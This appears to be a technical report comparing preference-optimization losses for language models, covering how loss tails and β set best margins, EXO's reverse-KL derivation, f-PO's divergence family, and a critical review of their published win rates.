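Suppose 99% of raters prefer the first response, β is 0.1 and an update has pushed the margin up to 60 nats. All six losses now pull the margin down, but with very different strengths. The downward pull is about five times as strong as the initial upward push for the squared loss and four times for the exponential. It is 7% of that push for the truncated quadratic, 1.5% for the logistic loss and 1% for the hinge. For the Savage loss, which is nearly flat at large negative margins, it is about 0.015%.

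A steep left-hand tail also makes a loss sensitive to mislabelled pairs. If the model favours the labelled loser by 30 nats more than the reference does, then at β = 0.1 the exponential loss weights that pair's gradient 20 times as heavily as at the start of training, the logistic loss 1.9 times and the Savage loss only a third as heavily. Much of the exponential loss's update therefore goes to fitting the mistake if the label is wrong, while the Savage loss is slow to correct the model if the label is right.

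### Best margins, and what they mean for β

Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the best margin for a pair considered on its own. For the exponential loss, the upward and downward pushes balance when p e^(−x) = (1 − p) e^x, so

ρ = (1/2β) log[p/(1 − p)],

which is half of DPO's best margin. For the truncated quadratic it is (2p − 1)/β, as for IPO, as long as p is strictly between 0 and 1. The Savage loss, in the form used by Tang and colleagues, has the same best margin as DPO. At β = 0.1 the best margins in nats are:

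| Loss | p = 0.75 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 11 | 46 | infinite |
| Exponential | 5.5 | 23 | infinite |
| Squared | 5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Truncated quadratic | 5 | 9.8 | anything from 10 up |
| Hinge | 10 | 10 | anything from 10 up |

The local ratio predicts these values well when raters are almost evenly split. The expansion gives a best margin of (2p − 1)/β′. For a 55% preference at β = 0.1, this is 2.0 nats for the logistic loss and 1.0 for the exponential, both correct to the first decimal. As the preference becomes clearer, the tail of each loss mostly determines its best margin, and the margins differ more between losses.

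To keep the same best margins when switching from IPO to DPO, a developer must therefore multiply β by 2 for nearly even preferences, by 2.2 at p = 0.75 and by 4.7 at p = 0.99. No multiplier works at p = 1. Since a dataset mixes easy and hard comparisons, one multiplier can match the two losses for only some of the pairs. Switching from DPO to the exponential loss is simpler, because halving β preserves the best margin for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

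Experiments agree with the direction of these conversions but not with their exact size. In Tang and colleagues' summarization experiment with labels from a preference model, the truncated quadratic had the same best β as the squared loss, while the other four losses mostly needed a β about ten times as large. The local ratio predicts a factor of 2 between the squared and logistic losses and no difference between the squared and exponential losses. The tails help to explain the larger gap, but β was varied in coarse steps, so the data cannot determine a conversion factor. The experiment with human labels showed no clear gap. A 2026 textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats β as an empirical choice that depends on the quality of the data, the strength of the reference model and how far the policy should move.

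β also affects the size of each update. The gradient of f(βρ) with respect to ρ is βf′(βρ), so halving β halves the initial push as well as loosening the restraint. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that most losses related to DPO share this extra factor, and proposes normalizing the loss to remove it. The slopes at zero differ between losses too. At the same β and learning rate, the squared loss initially pushes four times as hard as the logistic loss and eight times as hard as the Savage loss. To make IPO imitate the start of a DPO run at β = 0.1, a developer using plain gradient descent would set β to 0.05 and also halve the learning rate. Optimizers such as AdamW, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, cancel much of this difference in scale.

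### Where the analysis stops

The expansion is local, and the relevant distance is βρ. At β = 0.01, a margin of 50 nats still gives βρ = 0.5, so the quadratic approximation can be accurate for a policy that has moved far from the reference. If the loss is logistic and the labels are unanimous, even a large β does not keep training in the region where the approximation is accurate.

The table also gives the best margin for each pair in isolation. Pairs that share responses constrain each other, as the bandit example showed, so their margins may all differ from those in the table. Chen and colleagues note that with several responses the DPO optimum, unlike IPO's, generally has no closed form, so one has to solve for all the scores together.

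Pairs with different prompts also interact, because they share the network's parameters. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies this interaction by treating each margin as a linear function of the change in the parameters, an approximation that suits small changes. Under this approximation, a step that raises one pair's margin raises or lowers another's depending on how closely their gradients align. If some parameter change can give every pair a positive margin, continued DPO training makes the change grow without limit, and its direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin for a given size of change. The pairs that are hardest to separate determine this direction and therefore the relative margins of the other pairs, which may end up much larger than their own labels require.

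The original SLiC loss includes a supervised term that discourages the model from lowering the probability of the target text. GPO leaves this term out, and no choice of f can reproduce its effect.

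## Efficient exact optimization: matching the optimal policy through sampled responses

Efficient exact optimization (EXO) trains the language model π_θ to match the optimal policy π*. DPO and related methods use the formula for π* only to turn a reward difference into a margin, then apply a classification loss. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive the EXO loss from a KL divergence between π_θ and π*, and argue that DPO minimizes this divergence in the wrong direction.

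### Reward maximization as a fit to a target

The identity that yielded π* also describes this kind of fit:

E_{y∼π_θ}[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π_θ‖π*).

We can prove the equation by substituting β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z for the reward on the left. The two log π_ref(y) terms then cancel, leaving the right-hand side.

Since β log Z does not depend on the model's parameters, maximizing the regularized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to π*. This holds even for a policy that can never equal π*.

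The KL penalty in the objective compares the policy with π_ref, the starting point of training, while the KL divergence on the right-hand side compares it with π*, the policy that training should reach.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the identity statistically, with the reference as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Minimizing the reverse KL to a posterior is called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and describes the result as already known in research on control.

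Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. They cite one fine-tuning method that minimizes a forward KL instead and achieves comparable results. Reversing the KL in the penalty, by contrast, changes the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a forward KL penalty leads to a different family of optimal policies.

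### From every possible response to K of them

The reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses. Estimating it directly, as reinforcement learning does, requires new samples whenever the policy changes and gives noisy gradients. Ji and colleagues rewrite it as an average over responses from π_ref, each weighted by how much more or less likely it is under the policy than under π_ref, so a developer can generate all the responses before training.

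The obstacle is again the normalizing constant Z, and the reweighted policy that EXO uses has an unknown constant of its own. EXO avoids both constants by comparing responses only within a small sample:

1. For each prompt, draw K responses y_1, …, y_K from π_ref and score them with a reward model.
2. Convert the policy's log-ratios into shares that sum to one: p_θ(i) ∝ exp(β_π log[π_θ(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)]).
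3. Convert the rewards into shares in the same way: p_r(i) ∝ exp(r(y_i)/β_r).
4. Minimize KL(p_θ‖p_r), averaged over prompts.

An unknown factor common to all responses to a prompt cancels when the shares are normalized. The sums now have only K terms.

The coefficient β is split into two, β_π and β_r, with β_π β_r = β. A smaller β_r sharpens the target shares, and a smaller β_π requires the policy to move further to reach given shares. When the shares match on every sample, β_π times the log-ratio margin between any two responses equals their reward difference divided by β_r. The log-ratio margin itself therefore equals the reward difference divided by β, as under π*, however β is split. Setting β_π = 1 puts all the regularization on the reward, as in RLHF, and setting β_r = 1 puts it all on the policy, as in DPO.

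Take three responses with invented rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and let β_π = β_r = 0.5, so that β = 0.25. The target shares are proportional to e², e and 1. Training starts at the reference, where every log-ratio is zero and the policy's shares are equal:

| Response | Reward | Target share | Starting share | Initial push from EXO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0 |
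| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The push is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to each response's scaled log-ratio. For response i it equals

p_θ(i) × (KL(p_θ‖p_r) − log[p_θ(i)/p_r(i)]).

The loss starts at 0.31 nats and reaches zero when the log-ratios of neighbouring responses differ by 2 nats. The odds of A against B are then e² (about 7.4) times their value under the reference, as π* requires.

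Like the pairwise losses, this one does not change if all the sampled responses lose probability by the same factor.

### The two limit theorems

Ji and colleagues' first theorem shows that, in the limit as K goes to infinity, the gradient of the EXO loss equals the gradient of a reverse KL divergence to the optimal policy, whatever the model's current parameters. With β_π = 1, that divergence is KL(π_θ‖π*), so EXO moves the parameters in the same direction as exact gradient ascent on the RLHF objective. For other values of β_π, a blend proportional to π_θ^{β_π} π_ref^{1−β_π} replaces π_θ in the divergence, and the optimal policy for β_r replaces π*.

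The proof uses the fact that, as the number of samples from π_ref grows, the average of exp(r(y)/β_r) approaches the normalizing constant of the target, and the average ratio of the blended policy to π_ref approaches one. The shares therefore become normalized probabilities, and the sum over the sample becomes the reverse KL. This result applies at every step of training, which makes it a stronger kind of guarantee than DPO's equivalence theorem, which concerns only global minimizers.

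The second theorem concerns DPO. Ji and colleagues first generalize its loss to K responses with known rewards, by replacing the single label with the target shares:

−Σ_i p_r(i) log p_θ(i).

Apart from a constant, this is KL(p_r‖p_θ), which is EXO's KL with the two distributions swapped. As K grows, its gradient approaches that of the forward KL from the optimal policy to the blended one. Several later works repeat the result under different names. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends the construction to other divergences. It describes DPO as minimizing a "reverse" KL, but the expectation in its formula is still taken under the target.

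The push from the generalized DPO loss on each response is the target share minus the policy's share, so in the example the pushes start at +0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. This loss pushes B down immediately, while EXO at first does not push B.

The difference grows if the policy has almost stopped producing a good response. Suppose its shares for A, B and C are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The generalized DPO loss pushes A up with a strength of 0.66, while EXO pushes it up with a strength of only 0.05, because the reverse KL weights each response by the policy's share. EXO's mode-seeking would therefore make it slow to recover from such a mistake.

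### When the direction of the KL matters

The two directions lead to different policies when the model cannot express π*. Suppose a letter needs a greeting and a closing, each in English or French. π* assigns 49% probability to all-English letters, 49% to all-French letters and 1% to each mixture, but the model can only choose the two parts independently.

The best fit in forward KL uses each language 50% of the time in each part, so half of its letters mix the two. The best fit in reverse KL uses one language, say French, about 98% of the time in each part, so about 95% of its letters are entirely French, 5% are mixed and almost none are entirely English. The forward fit is called mean-seeking or mass-covering because it gives probability to everything the target produces, even if that means also covering the poor responses in between. The reverse fit is called mode-seeking because it concentrates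 on one of the target's peaks.

Ji and colleagues prefer the mode-seeking fit for language models, since a user sees one sampled response and wants it to be good. But researchers who need varied responses may prefer a mode-covering fit. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL causes reasoning models to settle on one way of solving a problem, and proposes an approximate forward KL over groups of samples.

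If the policy can express π*, the conflict disappears because both divergences are zero at π* and positive everywhere else. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves this, but swaps the labels of the two divergences. With exact rewards, K = 2 is enough to identify π*, provided the sampled pairs connect all the responses, because matching the shares within every pair fixes every margin.

The dispute over direction is therefore partly about how flexible language models are. A model that writes one token at a time can condition the closing on the greeting, so it can handle the letters. Ji and colleagues cite a proof from complexity theory that such models cannot represent every distribution of the form π*, but this worst-case result doesn't show how large the error is for ordinary rewards. On the other side, GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a two-peaked target with a bell curve and then with a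 flexible distribution that had a separate probability for each outcome. The bell curve showed the familiar contrast between the two directions, but the flexible distribution came close to the target under both.

They also point out that π* itself may have only one peak. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.001, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning, the higher-reward response is about 10^43 times more probable under π*. In another example, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference gives them log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. π* favours the response with reward 0.75 when β is above about 0.13, and the one with reward 1 when β is lower. A model can therefore lose variety in training because it fits π* well, whichever direction of the KL divergence is minimized.

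### The experiments of 2024

Ji and colleagues first tested EXO on a task where they could compute the true reward. They trained GPT-2 large to continue movie reviews from the IMDB dataset in a positive tone. The reward was the log-odds from a sentiment classifier. They evaluated checkpoints on 512 review openings, with four continuations each, and plotted average reward against KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

At the same KL, EXO obtained a higher reward than DPO when both learned from preference pairs. With samples scored by a reward model, EXO's curve changed less as K rose, which suggests that a few responses may be enough on this task. DPO improved from pairs to K = 4 but got worse at K = 8. Ji and colleagues interpret the decline as the mean-seeking behaviour their second theorem predicts, since a larger K brings the loss closer to the forward KL.

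For one review opening, the trained policies were also compared with an estimate of π* on 256 samples from the reference policy. EXO's policy closely matched the estimate on the more likely responses, while DPO's gave too much probability to unlikely ones. Ten further openings showed the same pattern. This is the most direct evidence that DPO is mean-seeking, though it comes from one small model and one task.

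They then used Pythia-2.8B on two tasks with human preferences: summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and helpful replies in dialogue. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of the SFT model and with the responses that human raters had chosen. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Summaries: vs SFT | Summaries: vs chosen | Dialogue: vs SFT | Dialogue: vs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
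| DPO, preference pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO, preference pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| DPO, reward model, K = 4 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO, reward model, K = 4 | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
| Best of 128 SFT samples | 83.5 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per comparison, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but EXO's 26-point lead over DPO on summaries is much too large for that. In a third test, with the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2 and a private dataset of instructions, EXO beat its closest competitors by 10 points according to GPT-4 and by 5 according to human raters.

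The win rate also varied with how β was split. With β fixed at 0.05, Ji and colleagues tried four splits on the dialogue task, using GPT-4 to compare responses with the SFT model's. The split with β_π = 0.5 and β_r = 0.1 had the highest win rate, 83.5%. The split with β_π = 1, at which EXO's limiting gradient matches that of RLHF, had the lowest, 76.5%. On 100 prompts that gap could be noise, but the results don't suggest that following the RLHF gradient more exactly produces better responses.

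### Two responses, often from another model

The theorems assume many responses sampled from π_ref, each with a reward. A preference dataset has only two responses and a label for each prompt, and another model often wrote both responses. In these experiments, the SFT models did not write the summaries and dialogues that raters compared. Ji and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the reference model on text from the same source as the compared responses to reduce the mismatch.

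Even when responses are sampled from π_ref, there may be too few of them. If the responses that carry most of π*'s probability make up one in a million reference samples, a draw of eight has about an eight-in-a-million chance of including one. The limit theorem still holds, but K would have to be impractically large for the limit to be a good approximation.

The results in the table also fit the theory poorly. If the direction of the KL explained EXO's advantage, its lead should be larger with four scored samples than with pairs, because the losses are then closer to their two limits. But measured against the SFT model, the lead fell from 26 points with pairs to 18.5 with four samples on summaries, and from 15 to 8 on dialogue. The reward model also changed between these settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample count, but something besides the direction of the KL probably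 contributed to EXO's advantage.

The shared coefficient is one possible explanation. Ji and colleagues trained both EXO and DPO on pairs with β_π = 0.5. EXO assigns the preferred response a target share of 0.999 instead of 1, because a target of 1 would make the reverse KL infinite. If a fraction p of raters prefers the first response, the margin that minimizes EXO's average loss is about 6.9(2p − 1)/β_π. For a 75% preference, that is 6.9 nats, compared with 2.2 for DPO. The same coefficient therefore restrained DPO more for nearly any majority short of unanimity. Ji and colleagues report tuning the coefficients for EXO on dialogue, but report no similar search for DPO. The IMDB curves are better evidence because they compare the methods at equal KL.

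The formula also shows that EXO does not recover π* exactly when trained on individual labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, π* requires margins proportional to the log-odds of the preference. DPO's minimizer has these margins, given enough data and a flexible policy, but EXO's margins are proportional to 2p − 1, like IPO's.

DPO's behavior on pairs can be described exactly, without taking a limit. Gopalan and colleagues' result on limited policy classes shows that DPO minimizes a KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with the expectation under the true ones. This is a forward KL in the convention used here, but it compares distributions over only two outcomes, "first wins" and "second wins", so there are no poor responses in between for the fit to cover. The compromise arises across pairs, when a network must give the same margin to pairs with different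 true preferences. If two equally common pairs have true preference probabilities of 99% and 30%, DPO's fit averages the probabilities and predicts 64.5%. Minimizing the reverse KL would average the log-odds and predict 87%, giving the more extreme preference more influence.

### Later readings of DPO as forward KL

The claim that DPO optimizes a forward KL holds only under certain conditions, but later work repeats it without them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the forward KL as a defect of DPO that EXO corrects. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) applies the claim to image generators and proposes a reverse-KL objective instead.

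*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) classifies DPO the opposite way, as mode-seeking, although it agrees that DPO does not minimize a reverse KL. Its argument considers single training steps in a model where each response has its own adjustable score and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of y_l raises every other response's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of these gains most. In this account, forward KL describes methods that only imitate good responses, without training against bad ones.

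The paper's experiments support that distinction. When the researchers rewarded short responses, which the reference rarely produced, DPO shortened the model's responses much more than imitating the preferred responses did. The two methods performed about equally well when the researchers rewarded a typical length. The accompanying theorem is weaker than the label "mode-seeking" suggests, because it guarantees a faster-growing gap between y_w and y_l only for suitably chosen data. It also does not contradict Ji and colleagues' theorem, because it describes updates on pairs, while theirs describes a loss with unlimited samples.

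## Preference optimization by f-divergence minimization: one target, many ways to approach it

f-divergence preference optimization (f-PO) keeps the target of EXO, the optimal policy π*, but lets the developer choose how to measure the distance to it. EXO and DPO correspond to the two directions of the KL divergence, and Han and colleagues replace the KL with any f-divergence D_f(π_θ‖π*). With a flexible enough policy and perfect optimization, every choice leads to π*. The reason is that a convex f lies above its tangent at 1, so f(t) ≥ f′(1)(t − 1). The right-hand side averages to zero under the target, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

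That argument assumes known rewards and unlimited samples. An ordinary preference dataset has two responses and a label for each prompt, and in that setting a small constant that smooths the labels limits the policy instead.

### Where the divergence goes

f-PO is easy to confuse with f-DPO, which changes the penalty toward the reference instead. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, show that the optimal policy under the penalty β D_f(π‖π_ref) satisfies

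r(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

provided that π_ref gives every response a positive probability and that f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. Under these conditions the optimal policy never drops a response completely, so the constant is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels, as β log Z does in DPO. Total variation and the chi-squared divergence fail the condition on f′.

Changing this penalty changes the optimal policy. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reverse KL penalty at β = 0.1 gives the better response a probability of 0.99995, while a forward KL penalty with the same weight gives it 0.95. The target in f-PO would stay at 0.99995 whichever divergence the developer chose, because f-PO keeps the reverse KL penalty in the original objective.

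*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) shows the milder optimum in experiments. On a dialogue task at β = 0.1, f-DPO with a forward KL penalty won 34.5% of comparisons against the preferred responses in the dataset, compared with 33.5% for the SFT model and 48.5% for DPO. The f-DPO model's answers were also nearly as varied as the SFT model's.

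### A divergence between two coin flips

For a labelled pair, Han and colleagues borrow EXO's smoothed label, which gives the preferred response a target share of 1 − ε and the rejected one ε, with ε between 0 and 1/2. The policy's own share for the preferred response is s = σ(βρ). The f-PO loss on the pair is

(1 − ε) f(s/(1 − ε)) + ε f((1 − s)/ε).

This is the f-divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability 1 − ε. Its derivative with respect to s is

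f′(s/(1 − ε)) − f′((1 − s)/ε).

If f is strictly convex, f′ is strictly increasing, so the derivative is zero only when the two arguments are equal. That happens at s = 1 − ε, which means

ρ = (1/β) log[(1 − ε)/ε].

The function f has dropped out. Every strictly convex choice has the same minimizer, and only ε and β determine where it lies.

| ε | Best margin at β = 0.5, in nats | At β = 0.1 | Factor by which the odds change at β = 0.1 |
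|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 22 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 46 | about 10^20 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 69 | about 10^30 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Han and colleagues introduce ε to avoid numerical problems, but it also makes the optimal margin finite. The loss no longer contains rewards at this point, so every pair has the same target margin, as in IPO.

DPO with smoothed labels is called conservative DPO, and *C2-DPO* says it avoids the problem of the vanishing KL constraint. That is formally correct for any positive ε, but a target that multiplies the odds by 10^30 constrains the policy very little. Heavier smoothing constrains it more but has a drawback. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a study of labels that express degrees of preference, gives a case in which conservative DPO fits the preference data accurately but puts the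 policy's peak in a region of low reward.

### How the choice of divergence changes training

A change in ρ changes s at the rate βs(1 − s). The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is therefore

βs(1 − s)[f′(s/(1 − ε)) − f′((1 − s)/ε)].

For EXO, f(u) = u log u and the derivative becomes

βs(1 − s)[βρ − log((1 − ε)/ε)].

The bracket is the distance to a fixed target, as in IPO's gradient. The factor in front equals β/4 at ρ = 0 and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows in either direction. For DPO, f(u) = −log u, and the factor s(1 − s) cancels, leaving β[s − (1 − ε)]. At ε = 0 this is the usual −βσ(−βρ).

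The α-divergence connects the two. Its generator is

f(u) = [u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α]/[α(α − 1)],

which approaches EXO's as α goes to 0 and DPO's as α goes to 1. Without label smoothing, the upward push on the margin is β(1 − s)s^(1−α)/α. Apart from the constant 1/α, this is DPO's push multiplied by s^(1−α). A lower α therefore takes weight away from pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, where s is close to zero.

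The next table compares each loss's push at different margins, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. Each entry is a percentage of that loss's push at ρ = 0, and a negative entry means a pull back down. The IPO row uses a version of IPO with the same 69-nat target.

| Loss | ρ = −50 | ρ = 20 | ρ = 50 | ρ = 138 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, same target | 172% | 71% | 28% | −100% |
| DPO, smoothed labels | 199% | 24% | 1.1% | −0.2% |
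| α-divergence, α = 0.1 | 6% | 31% | 0.9% | −0.0007% |
| EXO | 5% | 30% | 0.7% | −0.0004% |

DPO and EXO differ most on pairs that the model has moved 50 nats in the wrong direction. On these pairs, DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is twice as large as it was at the start of training, while EXO's is close to zero. EXO's loss levels off at log(1/ε), about 6.9, however badly the model misranks a pair. The loss is therefore not convex in the margin, even though f is convex, so it isn't one of GPO's convex losses. It most closely resembles the Savage loss, which treats mislabelled pairs the same way.

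At the other end of the table, neither loss does much to enforce the target. Close to the minimizer ρ*, the gradient for any smooth f is approximately

β² ε(1 − ε) f″(1) (ρ − ρ*).

EXO, DPO and the α-divergences all have f″(1) = 1, so near the target they pull the margin toward it equally strongly. With ε = 0.001, this pull is about 2,000 times weaker than IPO's at the same β and the same distance from the target. Training may well end before the margin reaches the target of 69 nats, and if an update overshoots it, the loss will barely pull the margin back. Raising ε to 0.1 lowers the target to 22 nats and makes the pull 90 times stronger.

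*APO* (Wang, 2025) finds the same pattern for larger groups of sampled responses. Near the optimum, changing α at most rescales the loss. It mainly affects how the policy approaches the optimum from far away.

EXO also regularizes less than DPO at the start of training. Near ρ = 0, the factor s(1 − s) barely changes, so EXO behaves like IPO with a target of 69 nats, while DPO at the same β behaves like IPO with a target of about 20 nats.

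### When labels conflict

The common minimizer depends on every label for a pair agreeing. If a quarter of the raters prefer the second response, their votes pull the margin toward −69 nats while the others pull it toward +69, and the balance point depends on the shape of the loss. These are the best margins at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001:

| Loss | All raters agree | 75% prefer the first response |
|---|---|---|
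| DPO, smoothed labels | 69 | 11 |
| Jeffreys divergence | 69 | 21 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.1 | 69 | 34 |
| EXO | 69 | 35 |

The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of forward and reverse KL, so its best margin falls between DPO's and EXO's. The choice of divergence therefore affects how strongly the model is finally restrained when the data contain conflicting labels that it cannot fit separately.

Kim and colleagues raise this objection to the two-response version of f-PO, which in general no longer has DPO's optimum. Their example is weak because it uses the Jeffreys divergence with ε = 0 and omits a term that becomes infinite in that limit. But the table shows that the objection also holds with smoothing.

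Their alternative, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), compares the ratio R = e^(−βρ) with the ratio of votes against the preferred response to votes for it. A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch as the gap between a convex function and its tangent. With enough data and a flexible policy, any strictly convex function leads to DPO's log-odds margins, even when raters disagree. The proof assumes that every preference probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

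With one label per pair, BPO can restrain the model less than DPO. In the version that did best on dialogue, the gradient on a pair grows as the pair separates. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 46 nats, it is more than 100 times its initial size. Kim and colleagues encountered very large gradients and clipped R at 0.01, which also acts as a hinge because it removes the gradient beyond that margin.

### Which KL is which

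Han and colleagues call DPO the reverse KL case of f-PO and EXO the forward KL case. Ji and colleagues use the opposite labels, as does this report.

| Method | Generator f(u) | Divergence | Name in the f-PO paper | Name in the EXO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXO | u log u | KL(π_θ‖π*) | forward KL | reverse KL |
| DPO | −log u | KL(π*‖π_θ) | reverse KL | forward KL |

The mathematics is the same, but Han and colleagues write the policy first in every divergence and name the divergence from that order. They acknowledge in a footnote that this convention differs from other work. They depart from it in their own review of related work, which describes EXO as minimizing the reverse KL.

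f-DPO adds another source of confusion, since DPO is its reverse KL case too. There the phrase refers to KL(π_θ‖π_ref), the penalty toward the reference, and the generator is u log u. Two papers thus give DPO the same label for different divergences, measured against different policies. The safest way to read any of these claims is to check which distribution supplies the expectation.

### Results on a small model

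Han and colleagues first compared divergences with Pythia-2.8B, the model Ji and colleagues used for EXO. They trained on preference pairs for dialogue with β = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, so the target margin was 13.8 nats. As they varied α, the win rate changed smoothly between EXO's level at one end and DPO's at the other, and it peaked at α = 0.1, near the EXO end. Among six divergences, the α-divergence generally did best, beating DPO by more than 20 points in some comparisons.

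They then compared f-PO at α = 0.1 with EXO's published results. The win rates, in percent and judged by GPT-4, were:

| Task and training data | EXO: vs SFT | f-PO: vs SFT | EXO: vs chosen | f-PO: vs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preference pairs | 83.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| Dialogue, preference pairs | 73.0 | 80.5 | 51.0 | 56.0 |
| Summaries, reward model | 88.5 | 87.5 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
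| Dialogue, reward model | 83.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 63.5 |

Ji and colleagues report 88.5, but Han and colleagues print the figure as 84.5, which makes f-PO appear to win a comparison it lost. With the original figure, EXO leads on both measures for summarization when training uses a reward model.

Each result is based on 100 prompts, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. The 7.5-point gain on dialogue is also hard to explain from the gradients, because f-PO at α = 0.1 weights pairs almost exactly as EXO does. The reward-model runs also differ in regularization, since f-PO used a total β of 0.035, while Ji and colleagues tuned EXO on dialogue with β fixed at 0.05.

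Kim and colleagues reran several of these losses on dialogue with the same size of Pythia model. They used the same SFT model and β = 0.1 for every method. Predictive entropy, in the last column, is higher when a model's answers are more varied.

| Loss | Win rate vs preferred response | Win rate vs SFT | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| f-PO, EXO case | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.32 |
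| f-PO, α = 0.1 | 52.0 | 75.5 | 2.30 |
| f-PO, Jeffreys | 51.5 | 68.0 | 2.44 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |

In Han and colleagues' comparison, f-PO at α = 0.1 led DPO by 19 points against the preferred responses. Here it leads by 3.5 points, on another sample of only 100 prompts. The two studies used different parts of the dialogue dataset and different sampling temperatures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the lead shrank mostly because DPO did better, which fits the earlier suspicion that the shared β of 0.5 had hurt DPO's performance.

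All four f-PO variants produced less varied answers than DPO on this task, as one would expect from losses with weaker mass-covering behaviour. But this doesn't always happen. When Kim and colleagues trained a different model, GPT-J, on summaries, f-PO with the Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 5.5 points higher than DPO against the preferred summaries and had slightly higher entropy.

### The benchmark runs

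f-PO's main result is a 45.3% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 44.7% for SimPO. Han and colleagues ran four such comparisons. The "Base" models had gone through SFT on a public dataset, and the "Instruct" models were the developers' own fine-tuned releases. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark with an AI judge.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | AlpacaEval 2: f-PO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | Arena-Hard: f-PO |
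|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 21.5 | 23.7 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 32.1 | 32.9 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 22.0 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 44.7 | 45.3 | 33.8 | 33.5 |

These runs are poor evidence for the theory of f-PO because they do not use the log-ratio margin. Han and colleagues replaced βρ with SimPO's length-averaged margin, scaled by β, minus a constant γ. They present γ as a stand-in for the reference policy's preference between the two responses, but γ is the same for every pair. The reference policy is absent from the loss, so minimizing the loss no longer means approaching π*.

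The choice of α is a further problem. Three of the four runs used α = 0.99, and the fourth, Mistral Instruct, used 0.925. Both values are near the logistic end of the range, far from the 0.1 that did best with Pythia. At α = 0.99, the extra factor s^(1−α) is 0.95 even for a pair whose scaled margin is −5. The loss is then nearly the same as SimPO's, and the difference between the two methods may be little more than tuning.

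Han and colleagues also report the best result over a range of α, which favours f-PO when the gaps are small. Kim and colleagues give standard deviations of 1.2 points for SimPO on Mistral Base and 1.5 for BPO on Llama-3 Instruct, so a lead of 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 is weak evidence that f-PO is better. The 4.8-point lead on Arena-Hard with Llama-3 Base is stronger evidence.

It is also unclear which data f-PO was trained on in the Llama-3 Instruct run. Kim and colleagues say it was the older of two preference datasets, the one behind SimPO's 44.7%. Han and colleagues name the newer one in their appendix, with labels from a reward model called ArmoRM. If Kim and colleagues are right, the two methods performed about equally, but if the appendix is right, f-PO did much worse, because SimPO reaches 53.7% on the newer data.

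### Later divergence-based methods

On the newer data, Kim and colleagues raised SimPO's score from 53.7% to 55.9% by applying BPO to SimPO's margin. The 2.2-point gain is larger than f-PO's, and this time both methods trained on the same pairs. But BPO has an extra tuning coefficient, and the run also mixed BPO's loss with the logistic loss.

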